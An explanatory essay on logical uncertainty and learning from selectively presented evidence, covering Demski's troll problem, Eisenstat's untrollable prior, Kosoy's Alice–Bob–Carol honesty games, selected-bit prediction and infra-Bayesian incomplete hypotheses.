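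Demski heard a similar suggestion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment. Someone there compared the problem to estimating the colours in a ball pit, where it matters whether the person showing you the balls picks them at random. A reasoner that expected the troll to keep presenting evidence against x would not need to change its mind when the evidence came. Demski didn't know how to model this. His version of the theorem already had the reasoner condition on "t is provable" instead of t, and the reasoner was still vulnerable. Conditioning on provability doesn't take into account who chose to present the proof, or when.

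He also began to doubt that learning a proof should be a Bayesian update. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, named after the logic of provability he had been using, he notes that an agent can trust its future self without knowing how that self will respond to each proof. If the agent learned that its future probability for a sentence would be 70%, it would adopt 70% now, but working out that future probability may take more computation than it can currently do. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced logical inductors, which take in theorems from a slow deductive process without treating each one as a Bayesian update, while Eisenstat found a way to keep Bayes' rule.

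### Eisenstat's prior

Demski describes Eisenstat's solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, published in January 2018. The solution draws sentences at random, one at a time, from a fixed probability distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. It rejects any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ever appears in the endless sequence of accepted sentences.

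The process checks only for contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". If it has drawn "A and B", it rejects "not A". But if proving that B rules out C takes clever arithmetic, it may still draw both. A program can carry out this limited check, though it can be slow.

Demski had used a similar construction before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as a model of what the reasoner will be told. When someone proves t, the reasoner conditions on the fact that t was the next sentence announced, not just on t. This is the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

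Suppose x and not-x each have a 1% chance of being drawn next. As long as the announcements so far don't settle x, the next draw could be either one, so the probability of x is between 1% and 99%. These bounds hold whatever else the troll has announced, because rejecting other sentences can only increase the chance of drawing x or not-x.

The same fact makes the prior computable. Every draw has at least a 2% chance of settling x, so the chance that 500 draws leave x unsettled is at most about 0.004%. A program can therefore approximate the probability of x by examining sequences of limited length, and it can calculate the length it needs in advance.

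A small example shows how this prior responds to the troll. Let x be the law "every number has property F", and let t₁, t₂ and so on be its instances, "1 has property F", "2 has property F". Give x, each instance and all their negations equal weight, and ignore every other sentence. At first x has a probability of 50%. The troll then announces "x implies t₁". Four draws now matter, and they are equally likely:

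- x settles the question in favour of x.
- Not-x settles it against x.
- Not-t₁ also settles it against x.
- t₁ leaves x at 50%.

The new probability of x is 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. After ten such announcements it is about 9%. The earlier kind of reasoner, if it gave each instance an independent 50% chance given x, would by then give x a probability of about 0.1%. The troll makes less progress here because each not-t can lower the probability of x only if it is drawn before x, and the weights of all these sentences must add up to 100%.

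Eisenstat's prior also converges. For any sentence x, some large but finite collection of sentences is almost certain to contain every sentence drawn before x or not-x. Once the reasoner has learned every logical relation among these sentences that the announcements will ever reveal, new theorems about other sentences barely change the probability of x. The final probabilities depend on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, but not on their order.

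This protection is weaker than it may sound. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out that the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. For example, at most 100 can have a weight of 1% or more. For almost all sentences, the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that they allow very wide swings. Another commenter replied that the beliefs still converge, so swings in the probability of any one sentence must eventually die out. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't limit how wrong the reasoner might be before then.

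### What the prior can't learn

The reasoner also never learns what the troll is doing. After a thousand announcements chosen to discredit x, it still expects the next one to come from the same fixed distribution. So Eisenstat's prior includes a model of where the evidence comes from, as it should given the ball-pit comparison, but the reasoner can't improve that model.

Demski complains in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that the prior is "dumb", because it doesn't infer a law from its instances and the law has to be announced. Suppose that, in the example above, someone then announces the ten instances. None of them can now refute x, so its probability rises from 9% back to 50%, but no higher. If the reasoner then hears "x implies t₁₁", it gives t₁₁ a probability of 62.5%. It would give the next instance the same probability after ten million confirmed instances, when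 Solomonoff's predictor would be almost certain that the pattern would continue.

Demski asked whether every untrollable prior has to be this unambitious, and his argument about the honest speaker was a first attempt at an answer. Of the four properties in that argument, Eisenstat's prior lacks the rich hypothesis space, because it assigns probability 1 to the speaker eventually stating either x or not-x, for every sentence x. A speaker who recited only the theorems of PA would never state either one for some sentences, so the prior gives that speaker probability zero. The honesty argument shows that a prior with a rich hypothesis space must lack at least one of the other three properties. If learning deep regularities requires a rich hypothesis space in Demski's sense, a reasoner with a computable prior can't both learn them and believe what is proved to it.

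Demski concedes that this doesn't directly address resistance to chosen orders. His argument rules out one very demanding kind of rich prior, whether or not anyone chooses the order of the proofs. It leaves open whether a computable prior that isn't rich in that sense could learn much more than Eisenstat's and still resist a troll.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, had already tried to build something in between. It gives up on assigning positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, because a reasoner that trusts a program to list truths may never know whether x will eventually appear on the list. But the post argues that the reasoner mostly needs only to check some of a program's outputs and then trust the others as they arrive. It can do this with a rule that rejects any sequence containing both "the program printed S" and "not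 S", which it can check without running the program ahead. The proposed prior draws many such rules at random, each with a time limit, discards those that conflict with what the reasoner has heard, and lets the remaining rules influence which sentences come next.

This comes close to an honesty hypothesis that a bounded reasoner could learn, but the post leaves serious problems unsolved. A rule that has fit everything so far may later reject both S and not-S, and the prior must then discard it. The post's author notes in an update that the prior could therefore become nearly certain that a rule has held so far but will lapse at some point. The goal was a reasoner that could believe such a rule would hold forever.

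## Alice, Bob and Carol: honesty with a time limit

Perfect honesty also has no time limit. One reply to *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* attributes the problem with the honest speaker to the word "ever" in the definition of perfect honesty. The reply is almost certainly by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment. It uses incomplete hypotheses, which constrain some observations and leave the rest open, an approach that Demski's post credits to her. Kosoy proposed trusting the speaker only up to a time limit, and she described a game to show what a bounded agent could do with this weaker condition.

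### The first game

Alice, the agent, deals repeatedly with Bob and Carol. Bob asks her yes/no questions, and her reward is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Carol tells Alice questions together with their answers. Alice knows very little about either of them at first and learns as she goes.

Honesty now connects the two by requiring that if Carol will ever give the answer Y to a question X, and Bob asks X, then Y is correct. Kosoy thought this was clearer than asking what a Bayesian believes about the theorems of PA, since we can look at Alice's answers and her score. The commenter who had doubted that Demski's result was about filtered evidence agreed, but found the connection to filtered evidence even harder to see.

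If Carol has already told Alice the answer to X, Alice only has to remember it. If she hasn't, Alice needs to know whether Carol ever will. An accurate model of Carol may not be enough, because Alice could run it for years without reaching X. Kosoy supposes that the full honesty condition is therefore too hard to compute and is missing from Alice's initial set of hypotheses. Alice then can't learn it, whatever she observes.

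Kosoy's substitute is that if Bob asks X at step t and Carol answers Y by step t + 1,000, then Y is correct.

A complete hypothesis would also have to supply probabilities for Bob's next question, and for the right answers to questions that Carol never mentions. Kosoy assumes that simulating Bob is too hard for Alice. Another commenter on the post used poker to explain why modelling other agents is often so hard. A player who wants to know whether an opponent is bluffing has to consider how the opponent expects the player to react, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player is thinking. The game is finite, so the regress may end, but the commenter argued that it grows too fast for any physically possible computer. An incomplete hypothesis can leave Bob's behaviour open and constrain only the correct answers to some of his questions.

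Kosoy then combines the time-limited condition with a full simulation of Carol. Once Alice learns this combination, she can answer at least those of Bob's questions that Carol has already covered or will cover in the next 1,000 steps.

Suppose that, according to Alice's model, Carol will say at step 1,500 that the answer to X is yes. If Bob asks X at step 200, the limit is step 1,200. Alice runs her model that far, doesn't find Carol's answer, and has to guess, which earns her nothing on average. If Bob asks X at step 600, the limit is step 1,600, so Alice finds Carol's answer and says yes 900 steps before Carol does. The substitute starts to help when Bob asks at step 500, because the limit is then step 1,500.

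This needn't take much computation. If Carol's remarks don't depend on what Bob and Alice do, Alice can run the model 1,000 steps ahead at the beginning, keep a list of the results, and add one step per turn.

### Every answer falls within some limit

The number 1,000 is arbitrary. If Alice can look 5,000 steps ahead, she can use 5,000 as her limit and answer X at step 200. For each question that Carol will ever answer, some limit is long enough, but no single limit is long enough for all of them if Carol never runs out of new questions.

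If Bob always asks the question that Carol will answer 1,001 steps later, Alice with a limit of 1,000 has to guess every time, even if the game goes on forever and Carol eventually confirms every answer. A limit of 1,001 would give Alice a perfect score, but Bob could then switch to questions that Carol will answer 1,002 steps later, and Alice would have to guess again.

With a finite list, honesty with a time limit can be as good as perfect honesty. Suppose Carol works through 10,000 questions, one per step, and at each step Bob picks a question from the same list at random. If Alice's limit lets her look 1,000 steps ahead, then at step 4,000 she knows the answer to Bob's question half the time, and from step 9,000 she knows every answer. If she could look 10,000 steps ahead, she would know every answer from the start, and removing the limit would not change her score.

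Even if the list is endless, Alice might be able to set a different limit for each question. If Carol goes through every possible question in order of length, Alice can work out the latest step at which Carol could reach X, although running the model that far may take too much computation. But if Carol is reciting the theorems of PA, no program can calculate such a limit for every sentence, by the earlier argument about the honest speaker.

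The time limit also affects what Alice can learn from Carol's record. Suppose Alice guesses no at step 200 and loses a point, so she knows that the right answer to X was yes. At step 1,500, Carol says yes. The 1,000-step condition doesn't cover answers 1,300 steps apart, so this agreement doesn't support it, although a person watching the game would count the agreement in favour of Carol's honesty. After ten thousand agreements like this and no failures, the person would probably conclude that Carol is always right, but Alice may have no hypothesis of that kind for the agreements to support.

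### What Demski wanted instead

Demski liked the example. He described "Carol's answers are correct" as "something very simple, and also impossible for a (bounded) Bayesian to represent". He saw it as a variation on what he calls calculator or notepad problems, which concern how to represent a reasoner that has, and needs, resources outside its own mind for computing or storing information. He had thought about these problems but, as far as he remembered, had never written about them.

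For example, someone with a pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers in a few seconds, though she couldn't do it that quickly in her head. To explain why she bets on the result, we have to attribute to her a belief like "the number on the display is correct". This belief is short, but it covers millions of products she has never worked out. A notepad plays a similar role for things she once knew and has forgotten. Carol is like a calculator, except that Alice can't choose the calculations.

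The game also resembles a case that Demski had looked for in his post without success, one with strong evidence for an "outside view" but no known "inside view", by which he meant a single consistent causal story. Alice has something like this, since she can see that Carol's answers keep turning out right but doesn't know what makes an answer to one of Bob's questions correct. Demski had also argued that an agent needs partial hypotheses of some kind to use all its computing power to predict its observations. So he and Kosoy agreed on a good deal, including that there are significant points against the standard Bayesian treatment.

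He objected to how the substitute would look to Alice. To an outside observer, she seems to be doing her best to represent honesty in a form she can compute, but she doesn't think of it that way because she "simply can't conceive of perfect honesty". He found this unsatisfying and possibly worrying for alignment, so he wanted an agent that explicitly suspected perfect honesty, though he added that one can't always get everything one wants.

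This preference can affect what Alice does as well as how she describes herself, even though both kinds of agent guess when Bob asks X at step 200. Suppose that before she guesses, someone offers to run her model for another 500 steps, up to step 1,700, in exchange for 0.1 points. If Alice suspects that Carol is perfectly honest, the offer could be worth accepting. Finding the answer would raise her expected reward from 0 to nearly 1, so a 20% chance of finding it would be worth nearly 0.2 points. If Alice has only the 1,000-step condition, she has no reason to give up any points, because nothing in it connects Carol's remarks after step 1,200 with the answer Bob wants now.

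Leaving out perfect honesty seems to have a real drawback. An agent that treats its time limit as an approximation can tell when a longer limit would help, but if the limit is part of the hypothesis, the agent can't tell unless its designers have also given it hypotheses with longer limits.

### A bet on what Carol would say

Demski proposed changing the game to include questions about Carol's honesty. When Alice gets one of Bob's questions wrong, someone could ask her to make a conditional bet on what Carol would say if Carol eventually got to that question.

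Suppose Alice has just wrongly answered no to X at step 200. She can now buy a ticket that pays $1 if Carol eventually says yes and nothing if she says no. If Carol never mentions X, Alice gets her money back. If Alice is certain that Carol is perfectly honest, she should pay anything up to $1. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that Carol is perfectly honest and a 20% chance that Carol answers at random, and Carol is equally likely to get to X either way, the ticket is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 cents.

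Alice doesn't need to run her model to work this out, because she already knows the right answer and doesn't need to know whether or when Carol will speak. So the bet tests whether Alice suspects perfect honesty, not whether she can compute everything that follows from it. An agent of the kind Demski wanted could pass with very little computation.

With only the 1,000-step condition, Alice can reason about part of the bet. She knows that Carol won't say no to X by step 1,200, since that would make "no" the correct answer. The condition gives Alice no guidance about anything Carol says later. Her model of Carol contains the answer, but she would have to run it to step 1,500 to find it.

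A single bet on whether Carol is perfectly honest would be harder to settle. One wrong answer would show that she isn't, but no number of right answers would prove that she is as long as she keeps talking. A bet about X pays out as soon as Carol mentions X, but if she never does, it stays open forever and Alice learns nothing from it.

### The second game

Kosoy also described a version in which Bob and Carol have the same role. Each asks Alice a question, lets her answer, and then reveals the right answer. Alice gets a reward whenever she is correct, no matter who asked.

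In this game, perfect honesty is tractable. It implies that the right answer to a question never changes, so Alice can act on it by remembering every answer and repeating it when the question comes up again, no matter who asked before or who asks now. There is no time limit. If Bob reveals at step 200 that the answer to X is yes, Alice will say yes when Carol asks X, whether at step 1,500 or step 1,000,000. This is much like Demski's bet, except that Alice doesn't have to commit until Carol asks.

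The word "ever" is still there, but Alice no longer has to search through future answers. Honesty requires that two answers agree, and she needs to use this requirement only when the second answer is due, by which time she has the first in memory.

Simulating Carol is also tractable in this game, provided that Alice can run her model as fast as Carol speaks. If she learns this second hypothesis, she can answer every question that Carol asks. Both hypotheses are incomplete, and they cover different situations:

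| Situation | From memory alone | From the model of Carol alone | From both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob repeats an earlier question | Right answer | No answer | Right answer |
| Carol asks a new question | No answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Bob asks a new question that Carol will ask later | No answer | No answer | Right answer |
| Bob asks a new question that Carol will never ask | No answer | No answer | No answer |

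When Bob asks a new question, honesty and the model together imply the right answer if Carol will ever ask it. But Alice may not be able to tell whether she is in the third situation or the fourth, because in either case she can run the model for as long as she likes and find that it hasn't reached the question yet.

Alice can learn both hypotheses, since she can remember past answers and answer all of Carol's questions. But learning each hypothesis doesn't necessarily mean learning their conjunction, which Kosoy concludes is intractable.

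For some versions of Carol, we can prove something stronger by reusing the argument about the honest speaker. Suppose Carol asks whether various sentences of arithmetic are true. She slowly works through all the theorems of PA, revealing the answer yes for each, and all the sentences that PA refutes, revealing the answer no for each. To make full use of honesty and her model, Alice would have to say yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence the first time Bob asked about it. That would separate the two sets, which no program can do if PA is consistent, however much computing power Alice has.

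Kosoy's claims about ordinary speakers are less precise. She gives no running times and doesn't define which hypotheses count as tractable. In the first game, she says only that the honesty condition "might be" intractable. The difficulty of the conjunction must depend on Carol. If Carol has only 10,000 questions, Alice may be able to run the model to the end and act on everything it implies.

The claim that honesty is tractable also assumes that Alice's memory can grow. After a million different questions, she needs a million stored answers. If her memory is fixed, she will have to forget some of them, and her honesty will again have a time limit, this time on the past. She could write the answers on a notepad, but then she would have to trust the notepad, which is one of the problems Demski said he had in mind.

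Even so, the second game is a good reply to part of Demski's complaint. It shows that a bounded agent can learn a form of honesty with no time limit and use it whenever a question comes up again. But if Bob is the first to ask X, at step 200, Alice still has to guess. The exchange ended with a friendly remark that it was absurd how much Kosoy was getting out of incomplete hypotheses, and the two didn't return to what Alice can conceive of.

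### Does Alice believe both things?

Kosoy also suggested that believing something means behaving optimally given that it is true, a view she called "behaviorist". On this view, Alice in the second game believes that Carol is honest, because Alice never gets a repeated question wrong. She also believes her model of Carol, because she can answer whatever Carol asks. But she doesn't believe the conjunction, because someone who behaved optimally given both would get X right at step 200.

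If belief is a kind of skill, it isn't so strange that Alice can believe two things without believing both of them together. Someone may be able to juggle and to ride a bicycle, but not do both at once.

The doubtful commenter was still confused because, even on the behavioural view, Alice seemed to need to know everything Carol would ever say in order to believe her model of Carol. Whether this is right depends on what people ask Alice. If she only has to answer Carol's questions as they come, she can behave optimally without looking ahead. But suppose Bob starts asking, "Will Carol ever ask about X?" Alice can't always answer, so she no longer behaves optimally given her model. By Kosoy's definition she has stopped believing it, although only the questions she gets have changed. This is a serious problem for the behavioural view, unless we say that Alice's beliefs are always relative to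 a particular game.

The word "optimally" causes another difficulty. If it means as well as any agent could do, then no program can believe the conjunction in the example with PA. If it means as well as Alice can do with her resources, then an Alice who remembers past answers and runs her model as far ahead as she can might count as believing it. This second reading may weaken Demski's complaint about the first game, since the Alice in that game is also doing roughly what she can, but it doesn't remove it. She could easily buy the ticket on Carol's answer or run the extra 500 steps, and the 1,000-step condition gives her no reason to do either.

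Demski's wish for an agent that *explicitly* suspects perfect honesty suggests a different view, on which Alice believes something only if she has an internal state that represents it, such as a stored sentence with a probability attached. Believing the conjunction is then easy. If Alice has one sentence for Carol's honesty and another for the model, she can join them with "and" and believe the result while guessing at X. We often talk about belief this way, as when we say that a mathematician believes the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether they settle some famous conjecture.

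The trouble with this view is that a phone can store the sentence "Carol is perfectly honest" without believing it. If the sentence never affected Alice's answers, her bets or what she chose to compute, it would be hard to see why we should say she believed it either. But the view does explain why the second game may not satisfy Demski. If Alice were only a table of questions and answers, she would get every repeated question right without having any concept of Carol or of truth.

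A proposal in the book chapter *Knowledge* falls between these views. It holds that believing something involves, among other things, taking it as given in all relevant inquiries, though the chapter's author admits that this is controversial. When Bob asks X at step 200, Carol's honesty and the model of Carol are both relevant. If Alice uses honesty only for repeated questions and the model only for Carol's own questions, she takes neither as given here. By this standard, she may not fully believe either one, which is a harsher verdict than Kosoy's.

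But an agent can take something as given without knowing everything that follows from it. Imagine an Alice who hears Bob's question and starts running her model to look for X, because she thinks Carol's answer would be correct whenever it came. She runs out of time at step 1,200 and guesses. She would have kept going if she could, and she would buy the ticket. It seems reasonable to say that this Alice believes the conjunction but doesn't know what it implies about X.

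This is close to the agent Demski asked for. Her belief in honesty has no time limit, and the limit of 1,000 steps applies only to her search. But neither Demski nor Kosoy explained in their exchange how she should adjust her confidence in the conjunction when she can't work out what it predicts. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it requires those predictions.

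## A sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before

An agent can learn one part of a world without modelling the rest. In the sequence 00 11 11 00 11 00…, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence that no program could produce. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even-numbered bits.

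The copying rule can also serve as a small model of honesty. Let each odd bit be a speaker's answer to a yes/no question, and let the next bit be the right answer, which the listener learns afterwards. The rule then means that every answer the speaker ever gives is right. The listener can use the rule without knowing what the speaker will say next, or why.

Hutter had asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff's predictor could learn such a rule, and experts could not answer the question for six years. It also arises in practice, as when a program learning to read handwriting sees an image, guesses the character, and then sees the correct label. A simple rule may map images to labels even if no computable distribution describes which images turn up.

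### Why the usual guarantee is not enough

If the whole sequence came from a computable distribution, Solomonoff's predictor would learn that distribution, including the copying rule. When the odd bits are uncomputable, we have only the bound on the predictor's total loss. One predictor in the mixture gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and copies it for the even bit, so it loses one bit per pair. The mixture therefore loses at most one bit per pair, plus a constant.

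But suppose the mixture does better than chance on the odd bits, giving the correct value a probability of 80% each time. It then loses only 0.32 bits on each. It could lose another 0.68 bits on every even bit, by giving the correct value a probability of only 62.5%, and still satisfy the bound forever. The bound applies only to the total loss, so good predictions of the odd bits can offset the mixture's failure to learn the rule for the even ones.

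### Programs that stop printing

Write M(x) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. Some of these programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). In effect, M always gives some probability to the sequence ending here. Solomonoff also defined a normalised version, which divides the missing probability between 0 and 1:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

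If M gives 45% to a 1 and 5% to a 0, with 50% missing, the normalised version gives 90% and 10%. Most researchers have used M because it is easier to work with and the difference seldom matters.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that it matters here by constructing a sequence that obeys the copying rule, but on which M's probability for the correct even bit falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often. Starting from a number n, a program builds up a string z while computing increasing lower bounds on the weight that M gives to each possible next bit. Whenever the bound for one of them exceeds 2^−n, the program appends the opposite bit to z. Each step discards at least 2^−n of the weight, so the process must stop. After that, neither continuation of z has a weight above 2^−n. But z itself has much more weight, because the program that built it needs only n as input, which takes roughly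 2 log₂ n bits to write down. That program prints z and then nothing more, and most of M's weight on z therefore belongs to programs that stop there. Joining many such strings together and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which many programs stop printing just before a copied bit.

M fails here only because its probability that there will be a next bit does not approach 1. Its probability for the correct even bit stays above some fixed positive level, and its probability for the wrong one becomes negligible.

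The normalised version does learn the rule, along with a large class of similar rules. Let f be a program that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or makes no prediction. Suppose f always halts, makes infinitely many predictions, and is never wrong about the actual sequence. Then the probability that M_norm assigns to f's predictions converges to 1.

If a program's output follows the sequence for a while and then breaks the rule, we can use f to detect the break and cut the output off there. This leaves a program that prints one finite string and stops, so it has to contain enough information to fix where it stops. On any infinite sequence, when n is large, programs that print exactly the first n bits and stop have a negligible share of the weight of all programs that print those n bits. Programs that break the rule after n bits therefore have a negligible share too. The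 proof gives no rate of convergence, which Lattimore and colleagues leave as an open question.

The condition that f always halts matters for honesty. In the copying sequence, the speaker answers before the listener learns the truth, so f only has to look back one bit. In the first of Alice's games, the rule would be "run the model of Carol until she answers this question, and predict the same answer", which never halts if Carol never answers. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules that may run forever, but they have not proved this. They do extend the theorem to rules that halt at every point along the actual sequence, so if Bob asked only questions that Carol would eventually answer, the normalised predictor would learn to answer them in advance. Alice can't use that predictor, however, because no computer can run it.

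### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Solomonoff's mixture contains only complete hypotheses, and the copying rule isn't one of them. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) makes the rule itself a hypothesis by defining an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it.

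For a single pair of bits, the copying rule excludes 01 and 10 but doesn't specify how to divide the probability between 00 and 11. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives 00 some probability p and 11 the remaining 1 − p. An equal mixture of the distributions with p = 20% and p = 80% has p = 50%, so it is also in the set. A complete hypothesis is a set that contains only one distribution.

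Incomplete hypotheses can also limit probabilities without fixing them. In Kosoy's example, a sensor with three possible readings gives a random one 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true of the same world, just as Alice could learn both that Carol was honest and how Carol would behave.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Kosoy why one shouldn't average over the set to get an ordinary distribution. She answered that there were several problems, one of them technical and specific to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The copying sequence shows another difficulty: averaging p evenly over its whole range gives 50%, which turns the rule back into the predictor that treats odd bits as coin tosses. As we have seen, competing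 with that predictor doesn't guarantee learning the rule.

Kosoy's theorem starts from any countable collection of incomplete hypotheses, meaning one that we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. She proves that there is a forecaster F with the following property. For every hypothesis C in the collection, and every distribution in C that might be generating the observations, it is true with probability 1 that

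lim (n → ∞) dₙ( F(x₁…xₙ), C(x₁…xₙ) ) = 0

Here F(x₁…xₙ) is the forecast for the whole future after n observations, and C(x₁…xₙ) is, roughly, the set of distributions that C still allows. dₙ measures the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of that set. Two distributions are close if every payoff that depends smoothly on the sequence has nearly the same average under both. For the copying sequence, Kosoy chooses a distance that gives less weight to observations further in the future.

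Suppose the collection includes the copying rule and the rule is true. Then, for any fixed k, the forecast probability that the two bits of the pair k places ahead will match converges to 1. This holds however the odd bits arise, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the forecasts.

### Gamblers and fair prices

Kosoy adapted her proof from the method behind logical inductors. Imaginary gamblers bet against the forecaster, which has to sell every bet at the price its current forecast makes fair. If the forecast gives the next pair a 70% chance of matching, a ticket that pays $1 for a match costs 70 cents. A gambler who relies on the copying rule buys the ticket and makes 30 cents if the rule holds. If this gambler could never make more than $30 in total, the price could be 70 cents or less for at most 100 pairs.

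The proof needs a gambler like this for every hypothesis C and every margin of error. Suppose the forecast is outside C by more than the margin. Because C is convex, a flat boundary can separate C from the forecast, as a straight line can separate a disc from a point outside it. This boundary corresponds to a bet that is fair under the forecast and profitable on average under every distribution in C. The gambler can therefore make the bet without knowing which member of C is true.

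Convexity is essential here. Suppose we knew only that a coin had either two heads or two tails. A forecast of 50% heads disagrees with both possibilities, but any bet on one toss that wins with the first coin loses with the second. Adding all mixtures of the two possibilities makes the set convex and puts the 50% forecast inside it, so there is no longer any disagreement to bet on.

The forecaster must find prices at which the gamblers, taken together, can't gain. Suppose that together they would buy tickets on the next bit at any price below 80 cents and sell at any price above it. At 80 cents they do nothing, so the forecaster says 80%. If they would buy at every price up to $1, the forecaster says 100%, because a ticket that costs $1 and pays at most $1 can't make a profit. A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices still exist when infinitely many gamblers bet on whole infinite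 sequences, as long as the bets vary continuously with the forecast.

Kosoy gives each gambler a limited budget and a share in the combined bet. Since the combination never makes a profit and no gambler can lose more than the budget, no gambler can win an unlimited amount. But if C were true and the forecast kept straying outside C by more than the margin, C's gambler would almost certainly win an unlimited amount. So the forecast must eventually stay within the margin, for every margin above zero.

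This proves that the forecaster exists but doesn't give a practical way to run it. Kosoy states that the paper sets computational complexity aside, and the fixed-point theorem doesn't give a method for finding the prices. She notes that the copying rule already fits an older machine learning method when only the next bit has to be predicted. That method, called "sleeping experts", combines predictors that sometimes make no prediction. Her theorem is meant for more general rules and longer forecasts.

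### A rival that copies the predictor

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, returns to Solomonoff-style predictors and removes the problem with the loss bound. The mixture could offset its losses on even bits with gains on odd bits because its rival treated the odd bits as coin tosses. Kusum uses a rival that gives the odd bits the same probabilities as the mixture does and follows the copying rule on the even bits, so the mixture gains nothing over it on the odd bits.

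Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't make this comparison, because the rival would have to compute the forecasts of the mixture, which is uncomputable. Kusum therefore uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that the agents of Meulemans and colleagues also rely on. Each query gives the oracle a machine, the bits so far, and a fraction p. The oracle answers yes if the machine's probability of printing a 1 next is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

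The oracle needs random answers because a machine can ask about its own output. Suppose a machine asks whether its probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints a 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

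When a machine might run forever and print nothing, the oracle's answers also determine how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1. Every machine then gives a complete hypothesis. The predictor that mixes them, ξ, is one of these hypotheses itself, so another hypothesis can use its forecasts. Call the rival ν. If it takes K bits to describe the rule, then for some constant c that doesn't depend on the rule,

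ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^−(K + c) × ν(x₁…xₙ)

We can divide both sides into the probabilities of the individual bits and take logarithms. The odd bits disappear, because ξ and ν agree on them. On the even bits, ν is certain of the correct value. What remains is a limit on ξ's losses from the even bits alone:

Σ (over even t) log₂ [ 1 / ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ] ≤ K + c

Suppose K + c is 50 bits. Each time ξ gives the correct even bit a probability of 50% or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 50 times in an infinite sequence. It can give the correct even bit a probability of 90% or less at most 328 times.

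Kusum proves a similar result for rules that put a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. The rival then uses whichever permitted probability is closest to ξ's own. If the rule requires between 60% and 80% and ξ says 50%, the rival says 60%. Let dₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast and the permitted range at step t. Under any distribution that obeys the rule,

2 × E[ Σ dₜ² ] ≤ (K + c) × ln 2

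With K + c again equal to 50, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most 1,733. Lattimore and colleagues left open a question about rules that give probabilities. This result also answers that question for the reflective predictor, but it remains open for the ordinary one.

These rules are more restricted than Kosoy's convex sets, because a program must be able to compute the limits. But the result bounds the total error and shows that an ordinary Bayesian mixture can learn to obey incomplete hypotheses without containing them. Kusum's predictor needs a reflective oracle. Programs can approximate some of these oracles in the long run, but with no guarantee of how close they are at any given time. A bounded agent therefore cannot run this predictor, just as it cannot run Solomonoff's.

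### Planning for the worst distribution

An agent needs more than a forecast to choose an action, and an incomplete hypothesis doesn't give a single expected reward for each action. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to extend the approach to decisions. Kosoy told AXRP (2021) that it was a framework for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, in cases where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* traces many of the difficulties of Bayesian learning to this problem.

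The basic rule is to value each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set and choose the action with the highest value. Suppose an agent that knows only the copying rule can buy a ticket that gains $1.50 if the next bit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. Before an odd bit, the worst distribution makes a 0 certain, so the agent declines. An agent that averaged over the set would expect to gain 25 cents and would buy, and an adversary could make it lose every time. Before an even bit that will copy a 1, every distribution in the set gives a gain of $1.50, so the agent buys.

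If the odd bits are nearly always 1, this caution can make the agent forgo large gains. The agent can do better if its collection also contains the hypothesis that they are nearly always 1, since it can then learn it. Without such a hypothesis, it will keep refusing a good bet.

The full theory needs more than sets of distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the theory's basic objects pair a probability component with an added number called an offset. The offset can represent what the agent's plan would have earned in situations that have not arisen, so that the agent doesn't abandon a good plan as soon as it makes an observation.

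How quickly can an agent learn to act on a hypothesis of this kind? Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies a simple case. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between options, or "arms", with unknown rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has its own set of distributions, which the agent doesn't know, and in each round an adversary chooses one distribution from the set for the arm that the agent picked. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true sets. The agent's regret after T rounds is

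R = T × V − (expected total reward)

For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, regret grows tenfold, so the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth.

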